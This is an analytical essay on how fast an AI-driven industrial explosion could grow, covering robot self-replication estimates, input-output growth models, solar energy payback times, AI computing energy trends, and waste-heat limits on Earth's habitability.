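2. **Robots replace the workers.** Robot factories can then build more robot factories without any people.
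3. **Nanotechnology takes over.** Machines on the scale of atoms do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

They estimate that the first stage would raise output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The tripling looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) cites research finding that management, research spending, computing and education explain only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors, which better management can't fix.

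Davidson and Hadshar base one of their two estimates of the second stage's first doubling time on American manufacturing. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to reproduce what they had. This leaves out the cost of labour, but robots can work day and night, which should more than make up for it. Abundant AI management might also cut the time by a factor of two to four, bringing the estimate to a year or less.

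The other method is to work out how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price depends on spreading the factory's cost over many years. If that period shrank from ten years to one, each robot's price would have to include ten times as much of the factory's cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

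Both methods give about a year, but the same appendix later gives the first doubling time as "a few years", so the estimate is rough.

### From one year to days

An industry that doubles every year grows exponentially, but at a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth speeds up because of learning curves, in which costs fall as an industry gains experience. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories produce twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Judging from other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost halves.

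If x must double n times for its relative growth rate to double, then dx/dt is proportional to x^(1 + 1/n). The exponent r is above 1, so the formula has a finite-time singularity. If the initial doubling time is one year, the singularity occurs after n/ln 2 years.

| Doublings of robots before the growth rate doubles | r | Years until the formula becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
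| 3 | 1.33 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 7.2 |

Learning curves give a reason to expect an r above 1, which White's law did not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already suggested a similar reason in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they argue that a workforce that can grow like any other product would restore increasing returns to scale. The middle row of the table is Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the whole economy. It comes from data on research spending, so it applies to robots only if research on them grows as fast as their number.

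In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. They check whether robots could reproduce that fast before the Earth ran out of room for them. If robots were as efficient as human bodies and used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. After that much growth, the middle learning curve gives a doubling time of a few hours and the slowest gives a few days.

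The factor of a billion is too generous because it counts from humanoid robots, which barely exist yet, while the power stations and steel mills that robots depend on already exist in large numbers. Five per cent of sunlight is 10¹⁶ watts, only 500 times the energy humanity uses now. If industry as a whole grew 500-fold, the middle curve would shorten a one-year doubling time to about six and a half weeks, and the slowest to about 15 weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concede that factories or infrastructure with a worse learning curve could slow the growth in robot numbers. They expect waste heat to eventually limit energy use on Earth.

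### How input-output tables give a maximum growth rate

Binder starts from government records of what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these *input-output tables* in the 1930s. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and other official data show how much equipment each one needs and how quickly it wears out. If people consume nothing, all output has one of three uses:

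x = Ax + Dx + K(dx/dt)

Here x is a list of every industry's annual output. A records the materials and services each industry uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed for each extra dollar of annual output. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. A computer finds the largest feasible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. Binder calls g the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the underlying theory.

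Suppose that each dollar of a single industry's output uses up 50 cents of materials and 7 cents of replacement parts, which leaves 43 cents to invest. If a dollar of annual output requires 70 cents of equipment, the industry can grow at 0.43/0.70 = 0.61 a year and double in about 14 months. I chose the numbers to match Binder's result for an economy that has free labour and uses its factories as much as today's economy does.

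Binder then makes the model more realistic in steps. The table assumes that factories run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance.

| Added assumption | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings take 6 months to come into use, equipment 1 month | 0.59 | 14 months |
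| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Most of the faster growth comes from automation. Today there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them, so most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Even the slowest case in the table corresponds to growth of 38% a year, more than 20 times as fast as the world's energy supply grew in 2025. Energy does not cause this acceleration in the model. Growth is also exponential, with no finite-time singularity, because Binder holds technology fixed apart from automation.

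The economy could not reach these rates immediately, because its current mix of output is not suited to such fast growth. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder therefore calculates the quickest transition between the two that does not lower living standards. He measures progress mainly by energy production, because every industry needs energy and it is the slowest of the critical industries to expand. If half of output were invested and new capital took six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. The first doubling is equivalent to growth of about 17% a year, ten times the present rate.

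### Energy payback time as a limit

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that building it took. Let P be the power an energy system produces and T its payback time. If all of that power goes into expanding the system, then:

dP/dt = P/T

If all the energy produced goes into building more energy supply, that supply grows exponentially at a rate of 1/T, where T is the energy payback time, and doubles every T × ln 2. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, so the supply of such panels cannot double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else limits production. The rest of the economy needs energy too, so with fixed technology it cannot keep growing faster than the panels. Any energy it uses also leaves less for building panels.

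Every industry that uses its own product, such as steel or machine tools, has a similar limit. Binder calculated payback times for an economy without human workers, in which factories run around the clock and firms don't need offices. I converted his figures from years to days.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
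| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The whole economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with today's energy sources, a doubling time of about 7 months. With today's kind of solar panels, the maximum is 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. The solar power industry by itself would limit growth to 0.64 a year, so it accounts for most of the slowdown.

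With today's energy sources, energy has the longest payback time, but free energy would raise maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year and cut the doubling time to about 6 months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. In a solar-powered economy, free energy would roughly triple the growth rate. The solar case matters because fossil fuels can't support this growth for long. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil, and that burning coal on the necessary scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

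### Solar panels designed to last one year

Binder next asked how quickly solar panels could generate the energy used to make them. Today's panels take about a year, mostly because they contain enough glass and metal to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, building panels to last that long wastes material, so his design lasts only one year.

The panel is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light so strongly that a thickness of half a micrometre is enough. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron, supply power at night. Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

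| Part of the system | Days of output needed to build it |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

Most of the energy goes into moving electricity. If factories stood next to the panels, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days. With the long transmission lines, it would still fall to 3.4 days if making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

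A payback time of 10.4 days would permit doubling in about a week, but building the system also requires smelters and factories, which take energy to build. When growth is slow, a smelter spreads that cost over years of output. When growth is fast, most smelters are new and have produced little. Binder estimates that this adds 154g to the payback time in days, where g is the growth rate per day. Growth cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so at the limit:

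g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of g = 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises it to 16 days. Binder's versions with and without storage and long-distance transmission have limits ranging from about 9 to 23 days. If the factories used as much equipment as today's do, the limit for the main design would be 32 days before adding processing and construction time.

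Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with a simple model in which equipment starts producing only after a delay L:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without the delay. If a is 1 a year and L is six months, growth is 0.70 a year. If factories became ten times as productive with the same delay, growth would rise only to about 2.7 a year, less than four times as fast. So Ord's argument about the minimum duration of a feedback loop applies well before growth approaches a singularity.

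Several parts of the solar design are unproven:

- Nobody has yet produced this type of perovskite cell on a commercial scale. The laboratory record is 28% efficiency, and the design needs 25% from a thin film that survives a year outdoors.
- The battery relies on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year.
- The factories are estimates. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to work out the lightest plant for each of 36 processes and how long it would take to build.
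- Robots have to do all the mining, manufacturing and installation, with only short delays between steps.

At 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, the design would also need more caesium and iodine than known reserves hold. Doubling every 16 days, a system that started at 20 terawatts would reach 100 in about five weeks. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and finding a cell that doesn't need caesium. Both may be possible, but five weeks is very little time to build a new industry.

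### Supply chains and materials

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examined the parts that robots need today. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gearboxes that convert a motor's speed into force. If all suitable reducers made worldwide went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

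Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots, so their forecast covers only the start of an industrial explosion.

Binder compares these numbers with his own model, which has more than 20 million robots after about four years. He considers the two broadly consistent until the economy becomes much larger, and argues that automating industry doesn't take many robots compared with the energy and raw materials it needs. This is a fair reply about the number of robots but a weaker one about individual parts, because input-output tables group thousands of products into each industry. A shortage of reducers could stop production even if the figures for machinery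 as a whole showed no shortage. Binder himself thinks that vehicles, robots and computer chips might limit growth more than energy does, and that their limits are harder to calculate from basic physics.

Power stations are another source of delay. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* cites an estimate, based on past projects, that a plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. Partly to avoid this delay, Binder chooses many small solar fields over nuclear power.

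Industry can grow quickly in wartime. Denain and Rivière report that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, close to Binder's maximum of 1.15 a year. But car factories switched to making weapons, so this was largely a transfer of existing capacity. An industrial explosion would have to keep up that pace after converting every useful factory.

Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in the cost of raw materials would slow growth only slightly. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But those economies took decades to double, which gave people time to adapt. Their history is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, and very weak evidence about one that doubles every two weeks.

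### Regulation, demand and human tasks

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects regulation to delay automation but not stop it. If one country bans robots, another can adopt them and become far richer within a few years, so he thinks that "someone would say yes". Competition does make a worldwide ban hard to maintain, but a country that adopted robots would need chips, reducers and machine tools, which its rivals could refuse to sell. Governments can also act quickly when they consider a technology dangerous. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily restricted exports of one of Anthropic's AI models within days of its release.

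Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description, because the work gives a maximum growth rate, and reaching it would still require people to choose to invest most of what they produce.

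Weak demand might limit growth. Melonee Wise, a former executive of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that demand is a bigger problem than building the robots. Wise was talking about today's robots, which can't do much useful work, so this objection would weaken if they improved. For the longer term, Binder replies that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But at one doubling a year, output would grow tenfold in less than four years. After that, growth would depend on people wanting new things, or on competition between firms or countries. Binder expects such competition to keep investment high, and calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

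Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds only if those workers can learn the remaining task. If it takes ten years of training, labour would run short much sooner. The remaining task would then limit growth, as scarce energy does in Stern's production function.

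### The Dyson sphere question

The later stages of an industrial explosion are much harder to assess. Denain and Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, discuss the common claim that superhuman AI would produce nanotechnology or Dyson spheres within a few years. They think AI research might well speed up as much as the claim requires, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies would be to build. Their essay proposes defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI systems can do, and estimating the time and resources they would need to build it. It doesn't make such an estimate for a Dyson sphere.

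They call the comparison with fruit flies "weak evidence". Fruit flies show that something physical can double in days, but a fly can't make steel or generate electricity. This objection applies to Davidson and Hadshar's maximum speed, since they chose the animals first and have no design for a machine that would double as fast.

Denain and Ho know of only one public example of the work they want, Binder's solar system. Its assumptions are explicit, so critics can test those about the catalyst, the plastic film or the factory delays one at a time. To the objection that the future is too uncertain for such work, they reply that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. They admit that they picked successful cases. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such a rocket was possible, not when one would be built.

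## What the AI industry shows about power and efficiency

Self-replicating factories exist only in models, but the AI industry already buys more power every year to get more capable machines. It is therefore the closest thing to a present-day test of the energy argument. If the argument is right, AI should grow mainly because the industry uses more energy and uses it more efficiently.

### A computing version of White's formula

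Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much computing a civilisation could do by multiplying three factors:

C = f × P × q

C is computing capacity in operations per second, P is the civilisation's total power in watts, f is the share of that power used for computing, and q is the number of operations per joule.

Dividing both sides by the population gives a formula close to White's. P per person is White's E, and f × q, the operations a society gets from its average joule, replaces his T. Sharma's version avoids two difficulties with T, because operations are a common unit and operations per joule can rise much further than conversion efficiency. But Sharma's formula is true by definition, as White's is when C means useful energy. It gives the amount of computing that a supply of energy allows, but doesn't show whether that computing advances anything.

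Sharma sets q at 10¹² operations per joule for 2026. Nvidia's B200 chip can reach about four times that when training AI models, but real workloads lose energy to cooling, moving data and idle time. To make the results easier to picture, Sharma divides them by the processing rate of a human brain, taken as 10¹⁶ operations per second. Published estimates of that rate run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain.

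The table assumes that 1% of all power goes to computing and that there are 10 billion people.

| Civilisation | Total power (watts) | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²³ | 0.002 |
| Type I (Sagan) | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁶ | 38 billion |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4 × 10²¹ |

Today's actual figure is lower because data centres used about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, and AI accounted for a minority of their work. Sharma estimates that AI computing that year ran at between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² operations per second, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

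The table's least realistic assumption is that operations per joule stay at the 2026 level all the way up the scale. Reaching Type I requires 500 times today's power, which would take about 310 years at 2% annual growth. The efficiency of AI chips has been rising by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that rate it would increase 500-fold in less than 19 years. A civilisation could therefore reach the computing capacity the table gives for Type I while staying near 0.73 on the Kardashev index. In Sharma's scenarios for 2035, giving everyone one brain-equivalent would use half of today's energy supply at 10¹³ operations per joule, 5% at 10¹⁴ and 0.5% at 10¹⁵.

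### Where the growth in computing comes from

Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven. Power has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year and computing by about 3.3, so operations per joule must have risen by about 43% a year, close to the 40% measured for chips.

Computing is the product of power and efficiency, so the fair way to divide its growth between them is to count doublings. Power doubled 1.2 times a year and computing 1.7 times, so power accounted for 70% of the growth and efficiency for 30%.

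Across the industry as a whole, too, better chips have not been a substitute for more power. The industry's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient, power grew about 1.9-fold and supplied roughly two-thirds of the growth. An earlier Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that computing grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled, so power supplied about three-quarters of the growth.

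So far this favours the energy argument, but nearly all of AI's additional power came from a rise in f, its share of the world's energy supply. The supply itself grew by 1.7% in 2025. The share can rise very fast while it is tiny, but the rise has to end. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they all ran at once. If that figure doubled every year, it would reach the world's current average electricity use, about 3,300 gigawatts, in under seven years. If f then stopped rising and the other two factors kept growing at their present rates, computing would grow by a little over 40% a year instead of more than threefold.

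Training runs, in which developers build a new model by adjusting it to large amounts of data, have grown faster still. The computing used for the largest runs has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Each year the power they draw has doubled and chips have become 40% more energy-efficient, which together explain a factor of 2.8. Most of the rest presumably comes from running the chips for longer. Energy per run has therefore grown about 3.6-fold a year.

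Sharma extends this growth to 2035 at three rates, starting from a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations that uses 83 gigawatt-hours. The table gives the results as shares of the world's present annual energy supply.

| Yearly growth in computing per run | Energy for one run in 2035 if efficiency stays the same | If efficiency rises by 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 4% of world supply | 0.2% |
| 4.2-fold | 20% | 1% |
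| 10-fold | 500 times world supply | 24 times |

The last row is impossible, and Sharma treats it as a stress test. The first two look feasible. They allow for a hundredfold to thousandfold rise in training energy, which Sharma wrongly says is in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. The agency expects data centres' total electricity use to double in five years, so a training run could use that much more energy only by taking a far larger share of the total.

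### Getting more from each operation

A model's abilities also depend on how well its developers use each operation. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and its much later gpt-oss-20b took about the same amount of computing to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Greater energy use can't explain the difference, because better chips would, if anything, have reduced the energy needed to train the newer model.

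Researchers measure this progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to the same level. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. "Effective computing" is the number of operations performed multiplied by this gain, which equals the number the old methods would have needed.

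The next table combines the tenfold guess with the growth of the largest data centres.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Share of it that goes to the largest site | 2.3-fold | 1.18 | 23% |
| Operations per joule | 43% | 0.51 | 10% |
| Better software and training data | 10-fold | 3.32 | 66% |
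| Effective computing | 33-fold | 5.04 | 100% |

These shares are very uncertain. If software improves only twofold a year, its share falls to 37% and the share from power, counting the first two rows together, rises to 44%. If software improves fiftyfold a year, its share is 77% and power's is 16%. Across this range, growth in the world's energy supply contributes almost nothing.

White's formula, Kardashev's scale and Sharma's formula all omit capability per operation. If a developer found a way to get the same answers with a tenth of the operations, K would not change. White's defenders could include this efficiency by counting services per joule in T, but test scores would be a poor unit for those services because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it much more useful.

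A better reply from defenders of the energy argument is that software gains partly depend on power. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress in software may therefore come from using a few good ideas at a larger scale. Other gains come from training small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the computing, but BERT had to be trained first. Companies also use many times as much computing for experiments as for the final training run, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

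For these reasons, the table understates what power contributes, though it's hard to say by how much. Epoch AI thinks most of the software gains come from better training data, and notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computing. The estimates are also shaky because they rest on few models, developers often keep the amount of computing secret, and some methods have produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

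This dependence on scale matters for a software-only intelligence explosion. In the usual model, AI systems that do research accelerate progress without limit if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Published estimates of this return on research effort fall on both sides of that threshold. If the benefits of better software appear only in larger training runs, the feedback loop will slow to the speed at which companies can add chips and power. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but the evidence for it weak.

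Even operations per joule can be a misleading measure. Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026 performs no more operations per joule than its predecessor on some kinds of arithmetic, because it draws about twice as much power, but it moves data to and from memory almost three times as fast. Improvements like this may help explain why the industry's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

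### What a falling price says about energy

Cost is easier to track than effective computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

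The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier results ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Electricity is a small part of the price of an AI answer, so a 13-fold fall in price does not imply a 13-fold fall in energy use. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owners spread the $38 billion over five years, running costs of every kind are about a tenth of the total. Free electricity would therefore lower the price of an answer by about a tenth at most.

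To get from price to energy, split the price of an answer into three parts:

price = operations per answer × cost per operation × markup

The markup is everything a company charges above its computing costs. Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the 13-fold yearly fall in price. The remaining factor of 8.7 must come from fewer operations per answer, busier chips or a smaller markup. If it all came from fewer operations, and chips also did 40% more operations per joule, the energy per answer would have fallen about 12-fold a year. The true figure is probably lower, because Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up, and a reader of their article noted that investors may be subsidizing some of the low prices.

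The price of a question limits how much energy it can use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, four hundredths of a cent buys 4 watt-hours, so GPT-5.6 Luna must use less than that per question unless OpenAI loses money on the electricity alone. Direct estimates are more useful. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives 0.1 to 0.6 watt-hours for a text question, and several to tens of watt-hours for tasks that involve long reasoning or agentic work.

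People have responded to cheaper AI answers by asking for many more of them, and for harder ones. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about a billion by June 2026. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and higher demand have outweighed the savings from efficiency. This looks like the rebound that Jevons described for steam engines, but nobody can say how much of the demand came from lower prices rather than better models.

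### Electricity use and the wait for more

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This was about 0.3% of the world's energy supply and 1.7% of its electricity use, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The data centre figure covers all data centres, including those that stream video and process payments.

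Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that digital services previously grew without a matching rise in electricity use because companies moved their computing from wasteful in-house server rooms to large, efficient facilities. AI companies already use such facilities, so they can't repeat that efficiency gain. Data centres' electricity use grew by almost 20% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

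This is much slower than the annual doubling of AI's power capacity, though the two don't conflict. Epoch AI reached its figure of 30 gigawatts by assuming that every chip sold runs at full power, then multiplying the result by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networks and other equipment. Real chips often run below their rated power, and some go unused for months until a building is ready for them. All the world's data centres together drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, about 9 more than the year before.

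Earlier in 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. In its November outlook it raised this to 1,000, Asianet Newsable reported, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. That implies growth of nearly 16% a year, a slight slowdown. The IEA attributes the slowdown to delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Developers have planned far more projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the local grids can support.

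More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, although many are solar farms and batteries that would help supply data centres. Some developers are building their own gas-fired plants instead of waiting. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, which has lengthened the queue for turbines.

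Most of these delays come from shortages of equipment such as turbines and transformers, not of gas. More energy would not relieve a shortage of memory chips either. Energy is one limit among several, but money has so far not been one. Five technology companies now invest more, mostly in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

Construction time also makes rapid growth harder to sustain, as it does in Binder's model. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the power of the largest data centre keeps doubling every ten months, a company that wants its new site to be the largest when it opens has to start building one nearly six times as powerful as today's largest. Ostrovsky is fairly optimistic that enough power will be available, because a company that can pay for the chips can afford the electricity. Elon Musk's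 company xAI got a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days.

### How Altman and Musk use the argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of the energy argument in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He called intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and predicted that both would become abundant in the 2030s. He wrote that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also described robots building more robots, chip factories and data centres, a feedback loop like the industrial explosion.

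Energy is easier to defend as a limit on progress than as its cause, and Altman gives intelligence and energy equal weight. His forecast that the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity is bolder. At Epoch AI's prices, the yearly cost of a data centre's buildings and equipment would have to fall more than eightfold just to equal its running costs. Altman's forecast depends on robots, because he expects automated construction to lower that yearly cost.

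Altman has a financial interest in the argument too. OpenAI needs investors to pay for Stargate, a data centre project with a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029. In April 2026, 0.3 gigawatts were operating. Altman has also invested in the nuclear fusion company Helion.

Musk appeals directly to the Kardashev scale. In 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as orbital data centres. Prisco, in *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, reports that Musk called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Musk referred to the scale again in a video that SpaceX released shortly before it sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX makes part of its money from launches, so it would profit from launching the satellites even if humanity never reached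 Kardashev II.

A million satellites collecting a megawatt each would provide one terawatt, about 5% of humanity's present power use. That would raise K by only 0.002, and humanity would still need about 18 trillion times as much power to reach Type II. The astronomer Jason Wright told Prisco that capturing all the Sun's output would take more material than the asteroid belt contains and was not "a realistic or desirable goal".

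Orbital data centres could still be worth building for other reasons. They would get near-constant sunlight and avoid the wait for a grid connection. The planetary physicist Philip Metzger, who has long argued for moving industry off the Earth, told Prisco that they could also address public opposition to data centres' use of power and water. But a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A one-megawatt satellite would need a room-temperature radiator of about 1,100 square metres, even if both sides of the radiator faced cold, empty space.

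Musk has also announced Terafab, a venture meant to produce more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity every year. Sharma puts its planned investment at up to $119 billion and says it had only been announced. Data centres on Earth cost $38 billion a gigawatt. At that price, customers would have to spend $38 trillion a year to use Terafab's output, about a third of the world's GDP.

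## Physical limits on energy use and computation

Heat limits how much energy people can use on Earth, while money and construction times limit how fast that use can grow. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that does useful work. A hammer's energy warms the nail, and a car's energy warms the road and the air. Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space.

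### How much warmer the Earth would get

Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that is 340 watts. The Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the other 238 watts. It also radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so its temperature settles where the two flows match:

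238 = τσT₀⁴

T₀ is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into radiated power. τ, about 0.61, accounts for the heat that greenhouse gases send back to the ground.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add human waste heat to this balance. If people release heat equal to a share h of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the left side becomes 238(1 + h). Dividing the new equation by the old one gives:

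T = T₀(1 + h)^(1/4)

The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. If human energy use reached 1% of that, or about 1,200 terawatts, it would be 60 times what humanity uses now. The Earth's average surface temperature would rise by about 0.7°C, from 288 K to 288 × 1.01^(1/4) = 288.7 K.

| Human energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
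| 20 (today) | 0.016% | 0.01°C | – |
| 1,200 | 1% | 0.7°C | 210 |
| 10,000 (Sagan's Type I) | 8% | 6°C | 310 |
| 88,000 | 72% | 42°C | 420 |
| 220,000 | 180% | 85°C, so the oceans boil | 470 |

Waste heat currently adds 0.04 watts per square metre to the Earth's heating, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted. If waste heat kept growing by the same percentage each year, the warming would be almost unnoticeable for two centuries, but another two centuries of growth would make the planet uninhabitable.

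The equation probably understates the warming because it treats the atmosphere as fixed, whereas warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam used it to calculate 0.36°C of warming from a forecast of waste heat over the United States and western Europe in 2100, while climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

### When the Earth becomes uninhabitable

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Warming of 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, according to models in which the loss of one species endangers others. At around 42°C of warming, a planet starts losing its water to space. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth. For humanity, they count from 1800. But energy use has since grown faster than 1% a year, so at 1% growth from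 today's 20 terawatts, the two thresholds are about 630 and 840 years away.

This result assumes that growth never slows and that all the energy becomes new heat. The growth assumption matters far more. If only a tenth of the energy became heat, the dates would be just 230 years later, but halving the growth rate would double the time until those dates.

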